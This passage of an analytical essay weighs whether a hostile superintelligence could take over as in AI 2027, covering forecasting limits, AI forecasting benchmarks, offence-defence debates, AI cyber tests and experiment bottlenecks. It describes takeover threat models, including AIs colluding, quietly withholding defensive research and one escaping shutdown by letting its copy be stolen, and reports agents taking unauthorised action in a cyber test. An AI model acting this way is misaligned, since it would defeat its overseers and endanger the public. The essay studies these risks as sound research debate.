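A small forecasting edge can compound through betting. If a market prices an event at 60 per cent and a forecaster knows the true chance is 70 per cent, the difference in expected Brier score is the same 0.01 as before. But the forecaster can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average. If they stake a quarter of their money each time, the fraction that maximises long-run growth, their money would typically grow by about 2.2 per cent per bet and double in about 32 bets. This assumes a steady supply of mispriced bets and a market deep enough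 to accept the growing stakes.

The arithmetic is different for a plan in which every step has to succeed. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, will work only 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the plan's chance rises to 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent to 90 per cent, so small improvements can matter a great deal even when each step is already likely to succeed. But if luck limits each step to 95 per cent however clever the planner is, a plan with 50 steps will work only about 8 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would want short plans with room for mistakes, and it might have to wait for a good opportunity, as Consensus-1 does.

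### Whether humans are near the ceiling

The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the level of the best humans. It makes the same point about exceptional people that Alexander makes with his bell curve, and adds evidence from the history of forecasting. In about 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the first serious measurements of how well people forecast, and he later identified "superforecasters", who were much more accurate than others. Around 2015, the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's predictions. According to the AI Futures Project, a sceptic would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at single superforecasters in 2010 and at unaided teams of them in 2020.

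This history shows that people have placed the ceiling too low before. But successive improvements can also get smaller as they near a limit, so the number of broken records is weak evidence of how much room is left. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting is a good example for its opponents to use. It thinks the room for improvement there may not be very large, and finds a limit near human performance more plausible in forecasting than in, for example, energy generation.

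A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues provides direct evidence that skill helps with longer forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, it found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This fits poorly with a strong version of Barak and Edelman's argument, although 300 days is still much shorter than a takeover that lasts nearly three years.

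The ceiling also depends on what a forecaster knows. In the example, 70 per cent was the best possible forecast given the available information. Someone who had read the private messages of the people involved might know that the chance was 95 per cent, which would lower the best expected Brier score from 0.21 to below 0.05. Agent-5, which has access to the government's secrets, would therefore face a higher ceiling than a superintelligence in a sealed room.

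### AI forecasters against the best humans

Forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers can test the sceptics' prediction directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recalls a disagreement between the commentators Nate Silver and Tyler Cowen over how long AI would take to match the best human forecasters. Cowen's estimate of one or two years was much closer than Silver's of 10 to 15.

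The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AIs with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. In October 2025 the best AI had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026*. Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question the following spring, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

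By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had several language models research each question and then combined their forecasts. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the middle value of their predictions on each question. The institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

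ForecastBench has a serious weakness as a comparison between AIs and superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the AIs with a frozen human baseline. The institute admits that its estimate gets less reliable over time, and planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

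A second criticism is that an AI could have matched the top scores on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which entrants are given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received. None beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. The result also fits the sceptics' view, since we would expect it if good forecasters and market prices were all close to the same ceiling.

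Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AIs answer the same new questions, and it hides the humans' answers from the bots. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters, the Pros, by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024 for a team of top bots against a team of Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a team that leads by 20 points gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the other team did.

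| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead fell from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to almost nothing a year later. Individual Pros still did well in the spring, when Metaculus found that nine of the ten beat every bot, although the ten-bot team almost equalled the ten-Pro team. By the summer, only four Pros beat every bot. The summer team result had a margin of error of about six points either way, which is too wide to show which team was better.

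On 5 September 2026, an AI won a more open competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The winning margin seems to have been small. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, about two weeks before the end, the leading bot was about 6 per cent ahead of the best human, with 660.6 points to 620.6. Its author, a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the questions reach only about four months ahead.

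Some AI forecasters have also made money. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The forecaster in the betting example would need about 500 successive bets to match that. The developer may have been lucky, since people rarely publicise their losses. Another start-up, FutureSearch, made a more ordinary 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September. These profits are compatible with Dominus's finding, because a trader can choose to bet only on prices that look wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores entrants on every question.

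Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting, especially humans working in teams. That prediction has held so far, since the Pro team still has a tiny lead. But AI forecasters caught up very quickly in 2026, and the scores don't yet show them stopping at the human level. The two most recent Metaculus seasons are too close together and too noisy to distinguish a plateau from a temporary pause.

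An AI that only matched human forecasters in accuracy would still be faster, cheaper and able to cover more questions. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. An AI can also follow thousands of questions at once and read sources that few people would bother with. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Even if more intelligence stopped improving the quality of each forecast, an AI could still gain by making many more of them.

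Strategy, however, requires a harder kind of forecast, about what will happen if an AI bribes a minister or starts a rumour. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that AIs were probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Success in the Metaculus Cup is therefore only indirect evidence that an AI could plan a takeover.

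### Results that would count against each side

The sceptics' case would be much weaker if AIs clearly and repeatedly beat a team of Pros who were free to use simple tools, especially on geopolitical and conditional questions. Showing this would take a larger contest than any so far. The spring 2026 contest's 99 questions left a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions at the same level of noise. The sceptics would also have to say in advance how big a lead counts as "meaningful", since otherwise they could dismiss any lead as human carelessness or bad calibration.

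If new AIs kept improving greatly at mathematics and programming for several years, but their forecasts were still only as good as those of the best human teams, even with more information and computing power, that would suggest a real ceiling on forecasting near human performance. This would count against the AI Futures Project, though the project could reply that it always considered forecasting a likely area for such a ceiling. It would have much more difficulty explaining the same pattern in negotiation and war games.

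Researchers could test Barak and Edelman's argument more directly by running simulated political crises in which a very capable AI plays against people assisted by a weaker one. Some games would cover a few days of simulated time and others several years. If the stronger AI won the short games but lost most of its advantage in the long ones, the result would support Barak and Edelman. If its advantage grew with the length of the game, small advantages would be adding up faster than chaos could cancel them.

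## The case that defences would improve as fast as attacks

Even if greater intelligence keeps bringing advantages, defenders may benefit as well as the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, argues this in *My response to AI 2027*, an essay from July 2025. He expects superintelligence later than 2027, but accepts for the sake of argument that it arrives then and is hostile. He objects that the scenario gives one AI "godlike economic and destructive powers" while leaving everyone else's economies and defences roughly where they were.

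Buterin thinks this contradicts the rest of the story. In AI 2027, cures for most diseases arrive before the attack, and Buterin notes that its infographic also shows a cure for ageing by 2029. He reasons that people with such medicine could protect themselves far better than they can today, including against the scenario's pathogens. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors and air filters in buildings by then.

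The argument is about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to stop the attack. Buterin wants to shift it towards defence by "armoring the sheep", which means making targets harder to hurt, rather than by hunting down every attacker. He fears that a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting attackers and use it to attack. Kokotajlo, who copied the essay to the forum LessWrong and answered it there point by point, thinks hunting attackers is sometimes the only choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy even if weaker ones are not. But catching murderers works because the police are stronger than the murderer. If the strongest AI is already hostile, making targets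 harder to hurt may be the only defence left.

### Three conditions for a defence

Buterin sets three conditions for protecting more than a small community of enthusiasts. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Their defences must be secure enough that one attacker can't hack them all at once. No single AI may control the information people receive, since it could then persuade them that they had nothing to defend against.

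He thinks security might or might not end up under local control. Some countries have a national police command and others have local forces, and new security technology would force all of them to reorganise. Governments could get lazy and all depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or they could combine local and open-source technology.

Kokotajlo agreed that such measures could prevent a quick and total victory for the AI, but he did not agree that they could win a war. Even if France's power grid withstood every hacking attempt, he wrote, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden answered that local control was supposed to deal with this, because one AI might not command all the forces even inside the United States. He doubted that police AIs could match the national military, but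 suggested that different companies could supply the AIs for different military units.

Kokotajlo replied that the United States could do this but wouldn't. He argued that it would slow the country down in the race against China, that officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AIs were loyal, and that those AIs would lobby against it. Two of these three reasons assume that the AIs have already won over the government. If they hadn't, the delay would be the only obstacle, and governments often accept some delay and expense to avoid depending on a single supplier.

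Buterin is most hopeful about information defences. He wants individuals to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AI might be clever enough to check OpenBrain's, but it is disloyal too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese system. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to test an AI's loyalty. The AIs would have to keep people from discovering such a test. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but an only slightly superhuman AI might find it hard.

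### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski made the most damaging objection, arguing that in this scenario AIs would design all the new defensive technology, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. They could withhold any invention that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. This largely removes the contradiction Buterin saw, because a cure for cancer wins the AIs trust without getting in their way. Kokotajlo answered similarly, imagining that OpenBrain and DeepCent buy up, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028, so that almost every new technology comes from their AIs. Demski added that even hundreds of AI companies might not help if they all trained their systems on similar data with similar methods.

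Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asked whether an AI could hold back defences without being detected. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back.

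Kokotajlo thought a hostile AI could get away with funding plenty of showy defensive projects while neglecting only those that would work against it, because people wouldn't agree on which omissions were suspicious. He compared this to OpenAI, for which outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would stop the company from gathering too much power. OpenAI might be pursuing none of them, but this causes no scandal.

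Finnveden replied that the result depends on who is asking. A few charities have little influence on OpenAI, but the government and most of civil society together would have a lot, and he thought OpenBrain's staff had similar power over their AIs. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company that was united in wanting defences and distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried. Davidson's test also gives people some defences to build from the experts' list, even if the AI contributes nothing.

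The AIs would also have to stay allied. Davidson asked why they would make deals only with one another, when a single AI that sided with people could expose all the rest. People can offer contracts that courts will enforce, whereas an AI planning to break the law gives its partners reason to doubt its promises. He compared such AIs to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. Finnveden answered that people would probably not make the AIs generous offers, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also expected the AIs to arrange things so that each kept some bargaining power afterwards. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals with one another. But he noted that a few people could make a credible offer without the rest of humanity, and that some AIs might be satisfied with a small share.

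Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questioned whether people would build defences in time even if they could. If gradual progress keeps defensive AI ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, or invested massively in fast defences. Buterin does set conditions for defence to keep up, but Yudkowsky's examples are good reasons to doubt that governments would meet them before a disaster.

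### How large a lead would be too large

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that if somebody else had a comparable, trustworthy AI, they could foil any particular plan of attack and prepare the countermeasures quickly enough. But he fears that an AI six months behind would lose, perhaps because the leading AI would think of a plan it had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would itself delay a company by more than three months.

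Davidson thought six months might be fine, because a takeover that depends on new factories and infrastructure takes years. He saw this as a reason not to merge the AI companies into one project. A merger would also remove the rival that Kokotajlo says people would need, although both of AI 2027's endings seem to include a rival.

The two men are thinking of different delays, one in research and the other in manufacturing. In the scenario, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If that pace lasted, a rival six months behind would be 26 years behind in research at the old speed, and even a one-month gap would amount to more than four years. Factories don't speed up nearly as much. If a rival reached superintelligence in mid-2028, six months after Agent-5, most of the robots would still be unbuilt. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for a war fought with robots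 and weaker for computer security, where an attack doesn't have to wait for a factory.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a similar exercise, in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, has a mostly trustworthy AI called Elara-3. OpenBrain's Agent-4 expects the company to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with the Chinese AI. After the American government orders the shutdown, Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of other governments. The two hostile AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. Meanwhile, the United States gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power, and Elara-3 overtakes both hostile AIs. The AIs then make a deal in which humanity keeps the Earth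 and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

The story's author thinks hostile AIs have an advantage because they can pick the field that most favours attack, while defenders have to protect all of them. Hostile AIs can also break laws and act without permission. A trustworthy AI has human support, which in this story means more chips, and it doesn't have to maintain a false account of itself. Even so, the author believes the hostile AIs would have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. Kokotajlo found the outcome slightly too optimistic, and the author admits to being more hopeful than the rest of the team about making AI trustworthy. The story shows what a defence might look like with a one-month gap, but it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is, because its author chose it.

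### Computer security as the first real test

Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour the defenders. An AI that finds bugs is as useful to a program's developer as to an attacker, and the developer can use it first. Once good bug-finding AIs are widely available, developers will run them on every new version and fix what they find before release, leaving nothing important for attackers to find. An attacker would have a large advantage only while it had a better bug-finder than developers did.

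For this to work, developers have to find nearly every serious flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one that the developer misses. If the developer catches 90 per cent of them, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the developer catches 99 per cent, the attacker still has about a 39 per cent chance, and at 99.9 per cent, about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same AI, the attacker will mostly look where the developer has already looked, so the defence will be stronger. But an attacker with a better AI may find the kind of flaw that the developer's AI misses.

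AIs became much better at attacking in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The next month, AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed a second simulation that no AI had finished before. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

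But nobody was defending those networks. The AI began with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results show that AIs can carry out long attacks on their own, but not how well they would do against a security team that also uses AIs.

Anthropic expected that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers, so it gave organisations that maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This partly answers Yudkowsky, since a company did organise a defence before a catastrophe. But the programme was one developer's voluntary choice, and it left out most of the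 world's software makers.

The web browser Firefox is the best example in support of Buterin's view. Its developers fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, then fixed 271 more that an early Mythos Preview had found in a single new version of the browser. The security expert Schneier (2026) called the number extraordinary in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. One of his readers objected to the headline because most of the flaws were not zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix. Firefox's chief technology officer was as optimistic as Buterin, judging by the quotation in PC Gamer's headline, *Defenders finally have a chance to win decisively*.

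The same figures also support Kokotajlo's argument. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview appeared about two months apart, and the later model found 12 times as many flaws in the same browser. A defender who had only the older model might have missed most of them. The comparison is rough, because the second search may have been more extensive. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Still, the first search clearly missed many flaws.

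Fixing the flaws has been much slower outside Firefox. Anthropic says progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, but only 97 of them, about 6 per cent, had confirmed patches. Many of these projects have few staff, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If patches continued at the average rate since the programme began in early April, fixing the rest would take nearly two years.

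That estimate may be too pessimistic, since many of the reports were recent and some projects may have fixed flaws without confirming it. Schneier found the data suspicious and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Later figures are hard to get. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic did not update its public list of disclosures from 22 May until nearly five months after the programme began.

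AIs may also introduce new flaws faster than people can remove old ones. Firefox's developers, as quoted by one of Schneier's readers, warned that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand. Buterin's argument holds only if developers check new code before releasing it, however fast they produce it.

Defenders can also have trouble controlling their own AIs. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The incident shows that a powerful AI isn't necessarily loyal to its owner, though it fell short of the secret alliance that Demski described. Buterin's defenders need AIs that are both powerful and loyal.

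### The gap between the strongest AI and the defenders' AIs

Most of this disagreement is about the size of the gap between the strongest AI and the best AIs that loyal defenders have. If the gap is small, the defenders can find most of what the attacker would find, but if it is large, they may not even recognise the attack. Kokotajlo expects a large gap because he thinks the leading companies will merge and their AIs will collude. Buterin hopes that governments and individuals will keep it small by refusing to depend on one AI.

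AISI has measured a related gap between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on short tasks and almost 7 on The Last Ones. AISI warns that these results don't show whether open models will also match the big jump Mythos Preview made in April.

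Today the gap between the strongest models and open models mostly helps defenders. Companies can give the strongest models to trusted organisations first, while criminals who rely on open models have to wait. In *AI 2027* the strongest AI is the attacker, so the same gap would work against defenders. Open models would then become more valuable, because people can run them without the leading company's permission. Buterin warned that hostility to open-source AI would be riskier in such a world, and Kokotajlo agreed. But open models also help criminals now, because users can remove their safeguards. They are also cheap. A long run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far.

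The importance of a gap in months depends on how fast AI is improving. AISI cites results implying that the length of software tasks AIs can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, an AI that is 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long. If AI research sped up as much as it does in AI 2027, the same gap would produce a much larger difference in ability. The most useful measurement would therefore be how far behind in ability a defender can be before it starts to lose.

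AISI could look for that point by adding active defenders to its simulated networks and giving them progressively older AIs. If defenders with a year-old AI usually stopped the newest attacker, Buterin's case would be much stronger. If they lost with an AI only three months old, Kokotajlo's fear of a six-month lead would look justified, at least for computer security. Researchers could test the loyalty of the defenders' AIs by planting flaws in software and checking whether the AIs reported them all, though a clever AI might recognise the test.

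Having each new generation of AI search the same software would test whether developers can run out of bugs to fix. If the next few generations found hardly any new flaws in Firefox's existing code, defenders would be approaching the state Buterin predicts. If the number of flaws found jumped twelvefold again, each new AI could still break software that had passed the previous one's checks.

A patch protects nobody until people install it, so the important figure is the time from finding a flaw to installing the fix on most affected machines. If that took less than four months for critical software, defenders with early access could usually finish before open models caught up. If it took two years, they would lose the benefit of finding the flaws first. They would have no such head start against a hostile superintelligence that was already ahead, so they would need to secure most of their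 software before one appeared.

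## Whether fast thinking can replace experiments and experience

A developer can test a software patch in minutes, so computer security can improve nearly as fast as AIs can work on it. The later powers in AI 2027 depend on machines, materials and living cells, which usually take longer to test. Engineers have to fire a new missile before they can trust it, and a new factory needs trial runs. How much a superintelligence could do in its first year therefore depends on how many of these physical tests it can avoid by thinking.

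### A century of thought in six months

At 200 times human speed, Agent-5 does a century of thinking in the first half of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that its copies could go through many scientific revolutions in that time. But scientific revolutions have usually needed new observations, and Agent-5 has only six months of new events to observe. Johannes Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from measurements that Tycho Brahe had made over about 20 years, and a century of thinking would not have given him those measurements.

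Agent-5's shared memory should partly make up for having only a few months of real-world experience. If 400,000 copies worked in real jobs for a month and pooled what they learned, they would gather about 33,000 years of experience, compared with perhaps 40 years in a human career.

However, all 33,000 years would pass within the same calendar month, so no copy would have seen how a decision turned out two years later. Agent-5 could study records of past human projects, but no such records exist for its own designs, which the story describes as generations ahead of human ones.

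### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the economists' idea of marginal returns to intelligence. Marginal returns are the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Similarly, he argues, a project with plenty of intelligence may be short of something else.

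Amodei lists other things that could limit progress, starting with the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another because each depends on the last. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and clinical trials. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

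Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time. An AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, or design an instrument to collect the missing data. His view is therefore more favourable to AI 2027 than the view that the limits are fixed. It is still uncertain whether getting around them would take one year or ten.

For biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make discoveries at least ten times faster, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, since too many things would have to go right the first time. Agent-5 is faster than the AI he describes, which thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people. But his doubt comes from the time experiments take, and faster thinking doesn't shorten steps such as waiting for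 a mouse to age.

His main evidence for the tenfold figure is that a few researchers make many of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. He adds that many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This is decent evidence that biology has overlooked opportunities, but weaker evidence for a particular number, because successful researchers also get better laboratories and missed discoveries look obvious only afterwards.

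The human limits Amodei describes apply differently to a hostile AI. He assumes that a well-behaved AI will obey the law, whereas Agent-5 would skip a safety trial if it could do so unnoticed. Yet in 2028 it still needs people to run its laboratories and approve its plans. Even in AI 2027, new medicines move through the American drug regulator at an unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow" pace.

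### How experiments limit a 24-month project

Suppose researchers spend 12 months of a 24-month project thinking and the other 12 waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 200 times faster cuts the thinking to about two days. The experiments still take 12 months, so the whole project is only about twice as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only two more days.

To finish five times faster, the project would have to take 4.8 months. After the two days of thinking, that leaves about 4.7 months for experiments that used to take 12. If the experiments consisted of 12 month-long rounds, each building on the last, the AI would have to succeed in fewer than five rounds or shorten each round to about 12 days. It could also do both, for example with eight rounds of 18 days.

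Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the slow part of a program limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The gain from faster thinking therefore depends heavily on how much of the project is thinking.

| Share of the 24 months spent thinking | Length with thinking 200 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.1 months | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.9 months | 4.9 times |
| 90% | 2.5 months | 9.6 times |
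| 99% | 11 days | 67 times |
| 100% | Under 4 days | 200 times |

The calculation assumes the experiments stay the same, which is pessimistic. Human researchers often run an extra test because it is easier than thinking harder. In the 12 hours it takes to grow an overnight culture of bacteria, each copy of Agent-5 could think for 100 days about what to try next. The key unknown is how many later tests that thinking would save.

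### Ways to shorten the experiments

Choosing tests cleverly can greatly reduce the number needed. If one of 1,024 ingredients is spoiling a product and each test takes a week, testing the ingredients one at a time would take about ten years on average. Testing half of them together, then half of those that could still be responsible, and so on, would identify the ingredient in ten weeks.

An even better plan takes only one week. The researcher gives each ingredient a different ten-digit number made of ones and zeros, then prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every ingredient whose first digit is one, the second contains every ingredient whose second digit is one, and so on. The ingredient that causes spoilage is the one whose number has a one for each mixture that spoils and a zero for each that doesn't.

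No intelligence could find the cause among more than 512 suspects with nine mixtures, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. If an AI had read enough to narrow the list to 16 suspects, it would need only four mixtures, but it would still have to wait a week for the results. In real projects the wait is usually longer, because several causes interact, results are noisy, and the true cause may not be on anyone's list.

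Noise also limits how small an experiment can be. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If an AI designed drugs with much larger effects, smaller trials would be enough. Covid-19 vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible. A drug meant to slow ageing would take much longer to test unless somebody found an early sign that it was working.

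Running experiments side by side saves time when they don't depend on one another. Amodei believes that most major discoveries in biology are independent, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once. That would increase the total number of discoveries but not necessarily make any particular one happen sooner. This matters for a takeover, which may need a particular weapon by a particular date. Parallel work also needs more laboratories, which somebody has to build and equip.

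An accurate simulation can replace some physical tests. AlphaFold, an AI developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, while a laboratory might need months to measure them. It learned from shapes that scientists had measured over about half a century. An AI can often predict new cases of a familiar kind, but it needs experiments to find out where its simulation is wrong.

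Automated laboratories save the time people spend sleeping, moving samples and setting up equipment, but they can't make the samples grow faster. One cell needs about 30 doublings to become a billion. Fast-growing bacteria can double every 20 minutes and do this in ten hours, but human cells that double once a day need a month.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics shows what fast thinking can do when it needs no experiments. Programs such as Lean can even check the answer, testing every logical step of a proof once somebody has translated it into code. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a nearly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model found the solution in about 88 hours, and translating and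 checking it took another 17.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by the same model, on 372 further problems. It claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Navier-Stokes work had needed a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, while Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each of the new results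 cost between $100 and $1,000.

Experts have not yet verified most of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that still only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

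A Lean proof also guarantees only the statement in the code, which may differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the two matched. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a related mismatch in the Navier-Stokes work, where the Lean code and the written paper contained different arguments. Hansen thinks the code describes a real solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result.

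The results are impressive even if only the problems with Lean proofs turn out to be solved. There are between 127 and about 156 of these, depending on whose count is right. Some may have stayed open because few people had tried them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, since they are oddly specific.

More thinking didn't solve everything, however. OpenAI claims results on only about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model. It has not published the failures, as Sutherland wants it to do. They could also help test AI 2027's view of what a century of thought can do. If the model solved most of them when given ten times as long to think, that would favour AI 2027's view, whereas solving hardly any would mean that even pure thought has steeply diminishing returns.

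People are now the slow part of mathematics. Many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long, and understanding them will probably take years. In October OpenAI also claimed progress on a famous problem in the mathematics of particle physics, in a 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until they are convinced it is right. An AI with its own laboratory could use a result before anyone understands it, but one that needs permission may have to wait for a committee like this.

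### The enzyme that Anthropic credited to Claude

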